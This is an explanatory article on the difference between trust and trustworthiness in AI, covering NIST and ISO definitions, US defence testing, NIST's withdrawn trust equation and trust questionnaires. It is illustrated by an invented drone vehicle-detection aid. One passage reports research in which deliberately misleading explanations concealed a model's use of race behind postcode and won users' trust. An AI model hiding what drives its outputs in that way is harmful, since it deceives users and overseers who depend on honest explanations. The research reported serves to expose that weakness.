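# Trust and trustworthiness in AI: the distinction, the NIST definitions, and their use in defence assurance

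## What the distinction is and who uses it

Trustworthiness is the degree to which an AI system deserves trust for a stated use under stated conditions. It is roughly a property of the system, though some writers would include the people it works with. Trust is the attitude of a person who expects the system to serve their goals in a situation where it might not. *Developing AI Trust* (Razin and Alexander, 2024), an introduction for military testers, draws the same distinction. It also shows that official documents use these terms loosely. For example, the final report of the US National Security Commission on AI mentions trust 132 times and applies it to users, managers, hardware, networks and strategic partners.

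### How trust and trustworthiness come apart

In an invented example, an AI aid draws a box around each patch of a drone image that it classifies as a vehicle, and a human analyst looks at the boxes and reports what is on the road. Suppose the aid finds 95 of every 100 vehicles on open ground in daylight, but only 60 of every 100 under trees.

Those rates don't depend on the analyst's opinion of the aid. That opinion can change because of a colleague's story, a polished interface or one bad morning. It can also stay the same when the aid changes. For example, if the developer retrains the model overnight and makes it worse, the analyst is just as confident in it the next day. The rates and the opinion can therefore change independently, which gives four cases.

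| The aid, for this use | The analyst | What happens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | Trusts it | The analyst works from the boxes and spends the time saved on doubtful images | The ordinary errors of a good tool |
| Trustworthy | Does not trust it | The analyst searches every image by eye, or turns the aid off | Slow reports, wasted effort, and missed vehicles that the aid had marked |
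| Not trustworthy | Trusts it | The analyst passes the boxes on unchecked and stops looking outside them | Missed vehicles and false reports, which reach a commander with an analyst's name on them |
| Not trustworthy | Does not trust it | The analyst ignores the boxes and searches by eye | The price of the aid and the labour it should have saved |

Over-trust, meaning more trust than the system deserves, is the more harmful mismatch here, though that depends on the job. Razin and Alexander say it generally leads to unmet expectations, disappointment and regret, but the results in their main case were far more serious. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot missile-defence system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18C, killing three airmen. The crews had the time and the means to see that the tracks were not missiles and to stop the engagements. According to Razin and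 Alexander, they failed to do so because they had been trained to trust the system rather than question it.

In the same war, Patriot intercepted all nine of the ballistic missiles it engaged. It had earned trust for intercepting missiles, and people extended that trust to telling friendly aircraft from missiles, though there was little evidence that it could do so reliably. Before the war, the Army had run a few intercept tests against aircraft, tens of tracking passes by live aircraft and hundreds of simulated flights. Friendly aircraft then flew tens of thousands of sorties, many with features that none of the tests had included. Razin and Alexander say that many factors contributed, so the case does not show that trust alone caused any deaths.

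Under-trust is harder to document than over-trust because it leaves no wreckage. In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) warn that operators learn to distrust a model whose failures nobody has mapped, and then bypass it in the field. This is a prediction, not a recorded incident.

The table is coarse, because trust and trustworthiness both come in degrees. The invented aid would change rows whenever the drone crossed from open ground to forest. The table also assumes that people act on their trust. Reliance is what a person does with a system, such as accepting its output or handing it a task, and it can differ from trust. An analyst with 20 minutes to review 400 images may accept the boxes without trusting them.

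### The organisations

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is an agency of the US Department of Commerce. NIST told a congressional committee that its mission is to promote American innovation and competitiveness through measurement science, standards and technology. It does not license or ban AI systems. Its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, the source of much of the vocabulary American agencies now use, is voluntary guidance. Organisations follow it by choice or because somebody with authority over them insists.

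NIST describes its AI work in terms of both trust and trustworthiness. In slides for an April 2026 webinar on AI agents, NIST (2026) said its AI programme aims to strengthen trust in AI and speed adoption, and to help government and industry make informed decisions about "AI trustworthiness and use". Measurement directly serves the second goal, but whether it also strengthens trust and speeds adoption depends on the results and on who believes them.

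The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish international standards, including many joint standards on computing. These are also voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. ISO and IEC have their own definition of trustworthiness.

The military testers are part of the US Department of Defense, which the administration has called the Department of War since late 2025. Three of its offices are relevant here.

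The first is the office for developmental testing, which deals with systems still in development. It sits on the research and engineering side of the department, and in February 2025 it published the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook*. An AI-enabled system is a sensor, vehicle, planning tool or other system that uses AI for at least one function.

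The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, runs a separate office that Congress created in 1983 to advise the defense secretary, according to MeriTalk. In operational testing, the troops who will use a system try it under realistic conditions. POGO, an advocacy group, says the aim is to find out whether a weapon will be useful in combat, not merely whether it meets its specifications. The two can differ widely. *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy* (Tate, 2021) cites AI systems for reading medical images that helped physicians find cancers in controlled experiments but raised costs without improving detection in clinical practice.

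This office has shrunk since May 2025, when the defense secretary ordered it to reorganise and cut its civilian staff. It had 89 authorised civilian posts that month, 30 in June 2025 and 45 by January 2026, totals reached by adding up figures in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit for Congress by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The number of programmes it oversaw fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, for several reasons. GAO found that the reorganisation and cuts had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes.

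The third is the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). Its mission, according to its *Organization* page, is to accelerate the department's adoption of data, analytics and AI. Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) reports that the January 2026 AI strategy gave CDAO seven "pace-setting projects" to lead, including one for AI-enabled simulation and testing. CDAO has also written frameworks for testing AI, which the developmental testers' guidebook summarises at length. The office therefore promotes the use of AI and also advises on how to test whether it works. These roles need not conflict, but they give CDAO a stake in both trust and trustworthiness.

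It is less clear who is responsible for assurance as a whole. The office that the Pentagon picked in 2022 to oversee responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). A presidential memorandum of June 2026 made assurance one of its four pillars, but Kane and Chaudhry point out that the memorandum named no office to provide assurance and directed no money to it.

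Two nonprofit research bodies outside the department, the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) and MITRE, do much of the thinking about definitions. Both run federally funded centres. IDA supplies analysts to the operational testing office. Tate wrote for IDA, Razin is from IDA, and Alexander is from the operational testing office. MITRE supports the developmental testers. *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems* (Pomales and Charnetzki, 2025), a briefing for those testers, states that the department now follows NIST's definitions of trust and trustworthiness.

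### What test and evaluation produces, and who decides

Testing means measuring a system, and evaluation means judging from those measurements whether it is fit for use. For the vehicle-marking aid, testers might run it on 10,000 images whose contents they already know and count the hits and misses. Evaluators might then conclude that the aid finds enough vehicles, in named conditions, to be worth an analyst's attention.

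The Department of Defense groups the purposes of developmental testing under four headings: describing performance, describing risk, informing the engineers, and informing the officials who manage the purchase. To describe performance, testers report what the system can do, where it falls short, which shortfalls are defects, and its performance envelope, the range of conditions within which it performs acceptably. An aircraft's envelope might specify ranges of altitude and speed and the permissible weather.

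Choosing what to measure is half the work. The department's guidebook gives the case of a chemical-attack detector whose contractor earns a reward for detections alone. Training then punishes every missed attack, false alarms climb, and the detector may become unusable. The same could happen to the vehicle aid. Two common measures are

recall = vehicles marked ÷ vehicles present

precision = boxes that contain a vehicle ÷ all boxes drawn.

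If 100 vehicles are present and the aid marks 98 of them along with 900 rocks, its recall is 98% but its precision is 98/998, or just under 10%. A contractor could truthfully advertise the 98% recall even though about nine in ten of the aid's marks would waste the analyst's time.

Testers advise the officials who decide whether a programme proceeds. For the largest programmes, the advice goes to the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment. In a major programme, approval at Milestone A starts work on maturing the technology, Milestone B starts detailed design, and Milestone C permits limited production. Full-rate production comes later, after officials have seen operational test results. Software programmes have release decisions instead of milestones. Safety authorities must also sign off before service members take part in operational tests. Autonomous weapons, which can select and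 engage targets without further human action, face two extra reviews by senior officials, one before formal development and one before fielding. The invented aid would not need these reviews, because it only draws boxes.

A commander must then decide whether to employ the system, and the operator who uses it in the field must decide each time whether to rely on it. According to Tate, the official and the commander need justified confidence before they authorise anything, whereas the operator needs to rely on the system only when that is appropriate. Test data partly meet both needs, but interface design and training also matter a good deal for the operator.

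The rules for these decisions have been loosening. The January 2026 strategy created a board that can waive testing requirements not set by statute, and it called for adopting the most advanced commercial models within 30 days of release. Kane and Chaudhry consider much of the loosening overdue but argue that squeezing evaluation into a month defeats the purpose.

### Why machine learning strains testing

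Nobody has ever tested a complicated weapon in every condition. If ten conditions might affect the vehicle aid (such as altitude, camera angle, light, haze and season) and each has five settings, there are 5¹⁰ combinations, nearly ten million. Conventional systems have the same problem. Testers measure at a few well-chosen points and infer the rest. The Department of Defense says that to do this, they must be able to describe the envelope, interpolate between the test points and extrapolate beyond them.

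Interpolation works when performance changes smoothly. Suppose testers knew that the aid's detection rate could never shift by more than one percentage point per 100 metres of altitude. The rate at 1,500 metres would then be within five points of the test results at both 1,000 and 2,000 metres. Engineers often have such limits for physical systems and know where they fail. For example, an aircraft's behaviour can change abruptly near the speed of sound, so they test there. For most machine learning, no theory predicts where such abrupt changes will occur.

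The department gives five reasons why traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Outputs are unpredictable in practice. Models can be sensitive to small changes in input, so a slight shift in shadow might make the aid miss a truck, and testers may never reproduce the exact image that caused the error. Some models are too complex and opaque for anyone to tell why they produced an output. They also have enormous numbers of parameters, the internal values that training adjusts (hundreds of millions in some vision models), and these mostly have no plain meaning. Finally, behaviour depends in complicated ways on the training data. An aid trained only on desert images may fail over snow, and testing it on images from the same deserts would not reveal the failure.

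Standard statistical test designs tend to make a learned system look more predictable than it is. The department recommends describing average and worst-case performance separately, using conventional sampling for the average and deliberately searching for failures for the worst case. Mathematical proof can sometimes put a bound on the worst errors. Designers can also pair the model with a simpler, more dependable one and a monitor that switches between them, but testers must then test the monitor and the switching too.

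Developers retrain models, so even a good result for one version may not hold for the next. The guidebook also leaves most of the detail on generative AI, which produces text and images on request, to a later edition, and describes its testing as "still in its infancy". The 2026 strategy calls for these models to be in service within a month.

Tests cannot cover every case, so somebody has to argue from the tested cases to the untested ones. Assurance is the authoriser's justified confidence that a system is trustworthy enough for a stated use. An assurance case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that the system is trustworthy enough for that use. MITRE's *AI Assurance* uses the word slightly differently, to mean a process for finding and managing risk over a system's life. Tate compares the present state of AI to early civil engineering, when it was often easier to build a bridge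 than to know how much weight it would bear.

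## Trust as a state of the person who relies on a system

An analyst's confidence in the vehicle-marking aid can change while the aid stays the same, so this confidence needs its own definition. Razin and Alexander cite a count of more than a hundred definitions of trust in technology. Three definitions are enough to show where they disagree. Management scholars wrote one for colleagues at work, engineers wrote another for automation, and Razin and Alexander chose the third for defence testers.

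### Three definitions

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, defined trust as the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of ...", where being vulnerable means having something to lose. The willingness must rest on an expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the person trusting, and it must hold whether or not that person can monitor or control the other party. The definition applies only if the person trusting perceives the other party to act "with volition". By this definition, a farmer who plants crops and hopes for rain takes a risk on the weather but doesn't trust it. The volition requirement also makes the definition an awkward fit for an image classifier.

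Mayer and colleagues distinguished trust from predictability and cooperation. A boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, and for that reason nobody trusts the boss with bad news. An employee may cooperate with a colleague they distrust if a powerful manager would punish the colleague for any betrayal.

They also proposed a rule for when trust leads to action. A person compares their trust in the other party with the risk they see in the situation, and goes ahead if the trust is greater. This risk excludes anything to do with the other party's merits. An analyst who trusts the aid equally on two days might therefore work from its boxes during a training exercise but search by eye before an air strike.

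Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The agent can be a machine. The definition draws on the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, who held that beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances permit. Mayer and colleagues had defined trust as a willingness, which is an intention rather than an attitude. Lee and See objected that workload and confidence in one's own skill also affect what a person intends to do, so a researcher who measures willingness may mistake their effects for trust.

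Razin and Alexander take their definition of trust from earlier work by Razin and Feigh. It defines trust as a state, brought about by the person trusting, in which the other party is "given power over some subset of the trustor's goals". The person must also believe that they could not have achieved those goals better alone. Under this definition, giving the other party power is part of trust itself. Razin and Alexander also describe trust as a cognitive state, such as an attitude or belief, which becomes an intention once it is strong enough. This description fits Lee and See's account better than the definition does.

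For most people the three definitions give the same answer. Leaving aside the condition about volition, they disagree about analysts like these:

| The analyst | Mayer and colleagues | Lee and See | Razin and Feigh |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Self-confident:** thinks the aid would help, but prefers her own eyes and will not hand over the search | Not trust | Trust | Not trust |
| **Newcomer:** knows almost nothing about the aid, but is trusting by nature and would accept its boxes tomorrow | Trust | Doubtful | Not trust |
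| **Overloaded:** expects the aid to do badly, but hands over the search because she would do even worse in the time | Not trust | Not trust | Trust |

Lee and See might not count the newcomer as trusting the machine, because they base that attitude on beliefs about the machine and she has hardly any. But they also allow for a general predisposition to trust, so they might count her.

The overloaded analyst is the hardest case for testers. If they applied Razin and Feigh's wording literally, they could record a rise in trust whenever a commander cut the time allowed for the job. An attitude is easier to separate from the pressures of the task, but it is less useful for predicting what a person will do.

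### What people confuse with trust

Perceived trustworthiness is a person's estimate of how far the system deserves trust. Two people can make the same estimate and still differ in how much they trust the system. Suppose two analysts both believe that the aid finds 90 of every 100 vehicles under trees, when it really finds 60. One is content to work from the boxes, but the other is wary of machines in general and is not.

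Mayer and colleagues attribute such differences to propensity to trust, a trait that is stable across situations. In their model, the estimate has three parts: the other party's ability, its benevolence towards the person trusting, and its integrity. Ability is specific to a task. Propensity matters most before a person has any evidence about the other party, and it also affects how much weight the person gives the evidence later.

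A person can rely on a system without trusting it, or trust it without relying on it. Suppose an analyst thinks the aid is poor, but her commander requires every report to start from its boxes. The usage log shows her accepting its output all day, and a stranger reading it would call her a satisfied user. Os Keyes, then a doctoral student at the University of Washington, argued in Real Life's *Standard Evasions* that people may use a system because they are trapped, not because they trust it. For instance, when employers impose work-tracking software on their staff, its use is not evidence that the staff trust it.

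Programmers show a milder version of the same thing. Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* that many developers distrust the accuracy of AI coding assistants but adopt them anyway. Some studies with co-authors at companies such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon have nonetheless treated a high acceptance rate for generated code as trust.

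An analyst may think highly of the aid but move to a desk that reviews pictures of open sea, where she never switches it on and the log shows no reliance. Her case fits the account of Mayer and colleagues, who hold that trusting somebody involves no risk until one acts on that trust. Lee and See, however, say that trust isn't a consideration when a person doesn't depend on the agent for anything. Her trust is probably best understood as an expectation about what the aid would do if she needed it. Lee and See also describe a more ordinary case of trust without reliance, in which operators trust an automated function and intend to use it but don't have time to engage it.

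Compliance is narrower than reliance and means doing what the system's output calls for. An analyst who reports every vehicle that the aid boxes, but still searches the rest of the image, complies with the aid without relying on it to find every vehicle. Razin and Alexander warn that compliance can become complacency, in which the person stops monitoring the system or thinking about its advice.

Razin and Alexander also cite research on simulated emergencies in which people followed robots that had already made dangerous mistakes. They say some experiments suggest that people under stress will follow a robot even when they neither trust it nor think it competent. They call this over-trust, but "compliance" is the better word if the people did not trust the robot. The remedy would also differ, because lowering people's opinion of the robot would do little good if that opinion was already low.

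"Assurance" also needs care in this literature, because *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right* (Israelsen, 2017) uses it for any property or behaviour of an artificial agent that raises or lowers a user's trust. A polished interface is an assurance in that sense, but it gives the official who must authorise the system justified confidence only in the interface.

### Trust or mere reliance

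Lee and See assume that people can trust a machine, but many philosophers would object. Annette Baier pointed out in the 1980s that people can betray those who trust them but only disappoint those who merely rely on them. Her example was Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours could use him as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been annoyed, but he would not have betrayed them.

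Baltes and colleagues report three requirements for trust that the philosopher McLeod drew from the debate since then. To trust others, a person must be able to be vulnerable to them (in particular to betrayal), to rely on their competence, and to rely on their willingness to do what they are trusted to do. The argument against trust in machines is that only someone with motives or commitments can betray, and an image classifier has neither. If the classifier misses a truck, the analyst has relied on a tool that failed but has not been betrayed.

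Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher on the expert group behind the European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI, called the term conceptual nonsense. He said that companies would use it for ethics washing, which means looking ethical without changing much of what they do. Other critics add that AI systems have no emotions and that nobody can hold them responsible.

Some defenders reply by adapting existing philosophical theories of trust to fit AI, and others by treating trust in AI as different from trust in people. There is some room for these replies because philosophers disagree so much about what turns reliance into trust that a few think there are several kinds of trust.

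Another reply is empirical. Lee and See cite laboratory and workplace studies in which people's trust in automation could be measured consistently and people tended to use the automation they trusted. These studies are good evidence that people trust automation, but much weaker evidence that trust is an appropriate attitude toward it, since people can also trust objects for which the attitude is inappropriate, such as the lucky charms sailors have trusted.

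Scholars also disagree about whether monitoring is compatible with trust, which matters more to the military than the argument about emotions. Some philosophers hold that a person who monitors another can't be open to betrayal by them, and so doesn't trust them. Ferrario and Loi, whom Baltes and colleagues cite, infer that explanations of an AI system's outputs cannot directly contribute to trust, because reading the explanations is a form of monitoring. If they are right, an analyst who checks the boxes as instructed does not trust the aid, however highly she thinks of it. Mayer and colleagues avoid this result because their definition applies whether or not the person can monitor the other party. Testers who want operators both to trust a system and to supervise it need such a definition.

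The dispute does not affect most of a test programme. The aid finds 60 in 100 vehicles under trees whichever word describes the analyst's attitude to it. But the dispute does affect what testers ask people. If machines have no goodwill, a question about the aid's benevolence is either meaningless or really about the company that made it. Keyes and two colleagues found something close to the latter when they interviewed transgender people about voice assistants. The interviewees expected Siri and Alexa to work, but worried about what Apple and Amazon wanted from the data. A tester who asked only about performance would have missed that objection.

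Philosophers also draw a distinction that testers can use without taking sides. Trust is well-grounded if it matches what the trusted party is like, and justified if it rests on good evidence. An official who approves the aid after reading a convincing but forged test report has justified trust that is not well-grounded. Someone who guesses the right level of trust by luck has well-grounded trust that is not justified.

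### NIST's draft equation

*Trust and Artificial Intelligence* (Stanton and Jensen, 2021), a draft NIST report (NISTIR 8332), attempts to quantify user trust. It starts from the observation that a system can meet all its technical requirements without anyone trusting it. It cites the psychologist Bonnie Muir's example of bank machines, which are the same for everybody. Some people use them and others don't, so the difference must lie in the people.

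Their equation begins with

T(u, s, a) = UTP(u) × PST(u, s, a)

where u is the user, s is the system and a is the context in which the user meets it. T is the user's trust, on a scale from 0 to 1. UTP, or user trust potential, represents what the user brings, such as personality, culture, age, gender, technical competence and experience with other AI. PST, or perceived system trustworthiness, is how trustworthy this user thinks this system is in this context. It breaks down further:

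PST = UX × PTT

UX stands for user experience, mainly how usable the system is. PTT is perceived technical trustworthiness, which Stanton and Jensen built from nine characteristics: accuracy, reliability, resiliency, objectivity, security, explainability, safety, accountability and privacy. It is a weighted sum:

PTT = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + p₉s₉

For each characteristic c, the weight p_c is its pertinence, or how much it matters to the user in this context. The user rates its importance from 1 to 10, which gives q_c, and dividing by the total of all nine ratings makes the weights add up to 1:

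p_c = q_c ÷ (q₁ + q₂ + … + q₉)

The other term, s_c, is sufficiency, or how good the system's score on that characteristic seems given what is at stake:

s_c = m_c ÷ r_a

Here m_c is the measured score, from 0 to 100%, and r_a is the risk in the context, from 1 (low) to 10 (high).

Stanton and Jensen described two hypothetical cases. In one, a doctor in a critical-care unit uses an AI system for diagnosis, with a risk value of 10. In the other, a student uses an AI system that picks music, with a risk value of 2.

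| Characteristic | Doctor's rating | Diagnosis system's score | Student's rating | Music system's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 9 | 90% | 9 | 90% |
| Reliability | 9 | 95% | 9 | 95% |
| Resiliency | 9 | 85% | 9 | 85% |
| Objectivity | 3 | 100% | 3 | 0% |
| Security | 3 | 99% | 3 | 30% |
| Explainability | 10 | 75% | 2 | 2% |
| Safety | 10 | 85% | 2 | 5% |
| Accountability | 10 | 0% | 2 | 0% |
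| Privacy | 2 | 80% | 5 | 0% |
| **Total of ratings** | **65** | | **44** | |

The paper calculates only the contribution of accuracy, but it gives enough figures to calculate PTT for both users. It also misprints 9 ÷ 65 as 0.1238 instead of 0.138. For the doctor, multiplying each rating by its score and adding the results gives 47.87. Dividing by 65 gives a weighted average of 0.736, and dividing that by the risk of 10 gives a PTT of 0.074. The student's products add up to 25.34, which gives a weighted average of 0.576 and, at a risk of 2, a PTT of 0.288.

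The diagnosis system therefore has better scores, even by its user's own priorities, but only about a quarter of the other system's perceived trustworthiness. Stanton and Jensen gave no values for UTP or UX. If both users had a UTP of 0.8 and a UX of 0.9, the doctor's trust would be 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.074, or about 0.05, and the student's would be about 0.21.

Dividing by the risk is a strange way to express the reasonable idea that people should demand more when more is at stake. A diagnosis system that scored 100% on everything would have a PTT of only 0.1 at risk 10, so nobody's trust in it could exceed 0.1. Stanton and Jensen interpret T, for illustration, as the likelihood that the user will trust the system. On that interpretation, it would be hard to explain why airline passengers are willing to fly when their lives are at stake.

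Adding the characteristics together causes another problem, because good scores can make up for a fatal one. If the diagnosis system's safety score fell from 85% to zero, the doctor's PTT would drop only from 0.074 to 0.061, even though she gave safety the highest possible rating.

The equation also doesn't fully match the idea behind it. Stanton and Jensen insist that trustworthiness influences trust only as far as the user perceives it, but m_c is the measured score. The user's perception enters through the ratings and the risk. The formula therefore cannot represent an analyst who has never seen the test results for the vehicle aid, or who misremembers them.

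The NIST draft presents the multiplication as an illustration and lists open questions, including how to rate risk and what scale to use for sufficiency. When NIST announced the draft in May 2021, Stanton asked for suggestions for experiments that could validate it.

### The critics and the withdrawal

In the public consultation, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit organisation, complained in *AI User Trust Comments* (2021) that the draft did not define its nine characteristics. The draft's table of contents listed a table of definitions that was missing from the text. The institute also objected that the equation accounts for only one user. A doctor uses the diagnosis system on behalf of a patient, who may distrust the doctor, the system or both. The same applies to the drone analyst, whose commander acts on her reports.

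Its third comment was a proposal to add loyalty, meaning how far a system serves the goals of a given person or organisation. A medical system loyal to the hospital might keep down the cost of care at the patient's expense. This is useful in light of the argument about betrayal, because testers could examine loyalty instead of the machine's goodwill. They could check whose interests the system's recommendations favour when interests conflict, without having to ask whether it cares about the patient.

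In a harsher essay, Keyes accused NIST of measuring whether people trust AI without asking whether the AI deserves it. The accusation is unfair to NIST's work as a whole, since Stanton and Jensen presented their paper as a complement to separate work on trustworthiness, but it is a fair warning about the equation. If a designer improved the interface enough to raise UX from 0.6 to 0.9, T would rise by half even if every technical score stayed the same. An organisation that took T as its target would have an incentive to make such changes.

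Anyone who cites NISTIR 8332 in support of a system today is relying on a withdrawn draft with an untested equation. Comments on the draft were due by 30 July 2021, and NIST said it would publish a final version after reviewing them. Instead, it withdrew the draft on 4 January 2023. The withdrawal notice gives no reason and lists no replacement. NIST keeps its page about the project for historical purposes and describes the work as a foundation for its later research on measuring trust.

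### What a questionnaire measures

Researchers usually measure trust much more simply, by asking people how far they agree with a list of statements about a system and combining the answers into a score. One widely used checklist, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000, has twelve statements, each rated from 1 to 7. Some concern dependability, while others concern whether the system is deceptive or has integrity. The philosophers' objection applies again here, because two people who agree about the vehicle aid may answer differently if only one of them thinks software can deceive.

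Razin and Alexander count more than 60 such questionnaires for automation, robots and computers, and their quality is very uneven. A single-factor questionnaire works for finding out whether somebody trusts a system. A multi-factor one divides trust into parts and can help to show why. Short questionnaires suit repeated use during a task that people can't interrupt for long, whereas long ones are better before and after it. Too many questions tire people and make their answers worse.

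A trust questionnaire needs evidence that it is reliable and valid. It is reliable if it gives consistent results, for example when the same person gives similar answers to similar statements. It is valid if it measures trust rather than, say, general enthusiasm for technology. Researchers often check validity by testing whether scores correlate with things that theory links to trust. Razin and Alexander regard the single-factor scales by Merritt and colleagues as well validated. For multi-factor scales, they point to a short one by Wojton and colleagues, a longer one by McKnight and colleagues, and one by Schaefer that has short and long versions.

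Most of these scales predate the present generation of AI, so their validation may not carry over. To test this, NIST researchers gave existing automation scales to samples of federal employees and of the general public, according to NIST's *Human-Centered SI* (SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's official term for AI since September 2026). Participants imagined using AI systems in various contexts and reported how much they would trust them. The scores were related to the predictors and outcomes of trust mostly as theory would suggest, and NIST used the findings to write questions for field tests of AI applications.

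This is encouraging, and it supports using the scales to compare people's attitudes. But because the participants were responding to imagined situations, the study can't show how well a score predicts what an analyst will do with a real aid at the end of a long shift. Razin and Alexander recommend combining questionnaires with measures of behaviour and physiology, because people can report only what they are aware of.

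A higher trust score is not always better. Stanton and Jensen describe an experiment in which people saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to work out the rule behind them. Most guessed "add two" and tried only sequences that fitted their guess, so they never discovered that any increasing numbers would do. People who were distrustful by disposition, or whom the experimenters had made distrustful, were more likely to try a sequence that broke their own rule. Some of that habit could help an analyst who is checking an aid's boxes.

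Validating a trust questionnaire shows that its score reflects respondents' trust in a system, but not whether the system deserves that trust. VentureBeat's *NIST's proposal to evaluate trust in AI models faces significant challenges* (2021) recounts work by the computer scientists Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani, who set out to mislead people about an AI system. Their explanations could hide the system's use of a prohibited feature, such as race, behind a correlated one, such as postcode. Users who saw misleading explanations could come to trust an untrustworthy system, and a valid questionnaire would have recorded that trust accurately.

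A score can still be indirect evidence about a system if the respondents have watched it work. Early experiments found that operators' trust responded sensibly to a system's properties. But this depends on which failures people can see. A score would be poor evidence about the vehicle aid, because an analyst who works from its boxes notices when one contains a rock but not when the aid has failed to mark a truck.

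Suppose the aid marks 60 of the 100 vehicles in a set of forest images and draws 30 false boxes. After the developer retrains it, it marks 45 vehicles and draws 5 false boxes on the same images. The share of boxes that contain a vehicle has risen from 67% to 90%, so the analyst sees far fewer mistakes and her trust score may well go up, even though the aid now misses 55 vehicles instead of 40.

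## How NIST and ISO define trustworthiness

An analyst's trust score can rise while the vehicle-marking aid gets worse, so officials need a separate definition of what would make the aid deserve trust. NIST has published several definitions, and ISO and IEC share one. The aid could meet one and fail another. If it kept its images secret and unaltered and never went offline, it would satisfy a definition NIST wrote for security engineers, even if it missed 40 of every 100 vehicles under trees. Under NIST's AI framework, those misses might disqualify it however secure it was.

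The oldest definition in the table below comes from *Trust in Cyberspace*, a report by the National Research Council, part of the US national academies. Washington Technology reprinted the definition in *what does it all mean?* (1999). Most of the others come from the entries for *trustworthiness* and *trustworthiness (system)* in NIST's online glossary of computer security. "SP" stands for special publication, a NIST series of technical guidance. CNSSI 4009 is the glossary of the Committee on National Security Systems, a US government body.

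| Document | Date | What makes something trustworthy | Covers | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Trust in Cyberspace* | 1999 | It is correct, reliable, private, safe, survivable and secure | Networked information systems | Fairness, explanation, accountability |
| CNSSI 4009 | 2015 | It gives others confidence that it can do its assigned tasks | People and enterprises | Machines |
| SP 800-37 Rev. 2 | December 2018 | It protects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, and people's privacy | Security and privacy | Whether the output is right |
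| SP 800-53 Rev. 5 | September 2020 | It protects confidentiality, integrity and availability, and people believe it stays within set levels of risk | Security, accidents and human error | Privacy, and any direct mention of correct output |
| SP 800-160 Vol. 1 Rev. 1 | 2022, from a 2004 source | It deserves trust to meet whatever critical requirements apply | Anything from a component to an enterprise | Which requirements are critical |
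| ISO/IEC TS 5723 and ISO/IEC 22989 | 2022 | It can meet stakeholders' expectations in a way that somebody can verify | Products, services, technology, data and organisations | Whose expectations count, and how high they should be |
| AI Risk Management Framework | January 2023 | It has seven characteristics, in a balance that suits its use | AI systems, from accuracy to fairness | Thresholds, weights and a one-sentence definition |

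### ISO and IEC: expectations that somebody can verify

ISO and IEC define trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way. The definition appears in ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022, a vocabulary of trustworthiness, and in ISO/IEC 22989:2022, a general vocabulary of AI. The first is a technical specification (TS), which ranks below a full international standard. According to a note to the definition, the relevant characteristics, such as reliability, safety, security or transparency, depend on the sector and the product.

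The reference to expectations makes the definition flexible, but it also means that the same system can be trustworthy to one stakeholder and not to another. If the aid finds 60 of every 100 vehicles under trees, it satisfies a commander who expects 60 but fails one who expects 90. A supplier could therefore make a product more trustworthy by persuading its customers to expect less. This can still help the customer, since a commander who knows to expect 60 can plan for the other 40. A harder problem is that stakeholders want different things. Troops on the road want the aid to miss nothing, whereas the analyst also wants few false boxes, and the definition provides no way to rank these demands.

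Because the ISO definition includes the word "verifiable", somebody must at least be able to check that a system is trustworthy. In ordinary speech, an untested aid might deserve trust even if nobody could find that out. A learned system faces millions of combinations of conditions, so whether it qualifies depends largely on what counts as checking. Hardly any such system would qualify if checking meant proof for every case, but many could if a well-designed sample were enough.

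One definition in NIST's *trustworthiness* entry, also from SP 800-160, is similar. It describes a trustworthy component as "demonstrably compliant with its stated requirements". Testers would probably find this easier to apply, because somebody has to write the requirements down. But a component can comply fully with requirements that omit what its users need.

### NIST's security definition and its origin

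SP 800-37 Rev. 2, NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), defines trustworthiness as the degree to which people can expect a system to preserve the confidentiality, integrity and availability of its information "across the full range of threats and individuals' privacy". The document covers how organisations assess and authorise their information systems, and is separate from the AI Risk Management Framework despite the similar title.

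For the vehicle aid, confidentiality means that the enemy can't see the drone images. Integrity means that nobody can alter the images or the boxes without permission, and availability means that the aid works when the analyst needs it. The aid can have all three properties and still put the boxes in the wrong places.

Privacy fits the sentence badly because, read literally, it is one of the things that the information has to be protected from. It looks like a later addition, since an older version of the sentence in SP 800-53 Rev. 4, NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Federal Information Systems and Organizations* (2013), doesn't include it. NIST withdrew that edition in September 2021, a year after publishing its successor.

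The InterPARES Trust terminology database for records specialists quotes the 2013 version in its entry for *trustworthiness*. In that version, systems had to preserve the three qualities only "with some degree of confidence" and "across a range of threats". By 2018 NIST had dropped the first phrase, widened the second to the full range of threats, and added privacy. SP 800-53 Rev. 5 kept the stronger wording in 2020 but omitted privacy. A definition that includes privacy therefore points to the 2018 document, though the rest of the sentence dates back to at least 2013.

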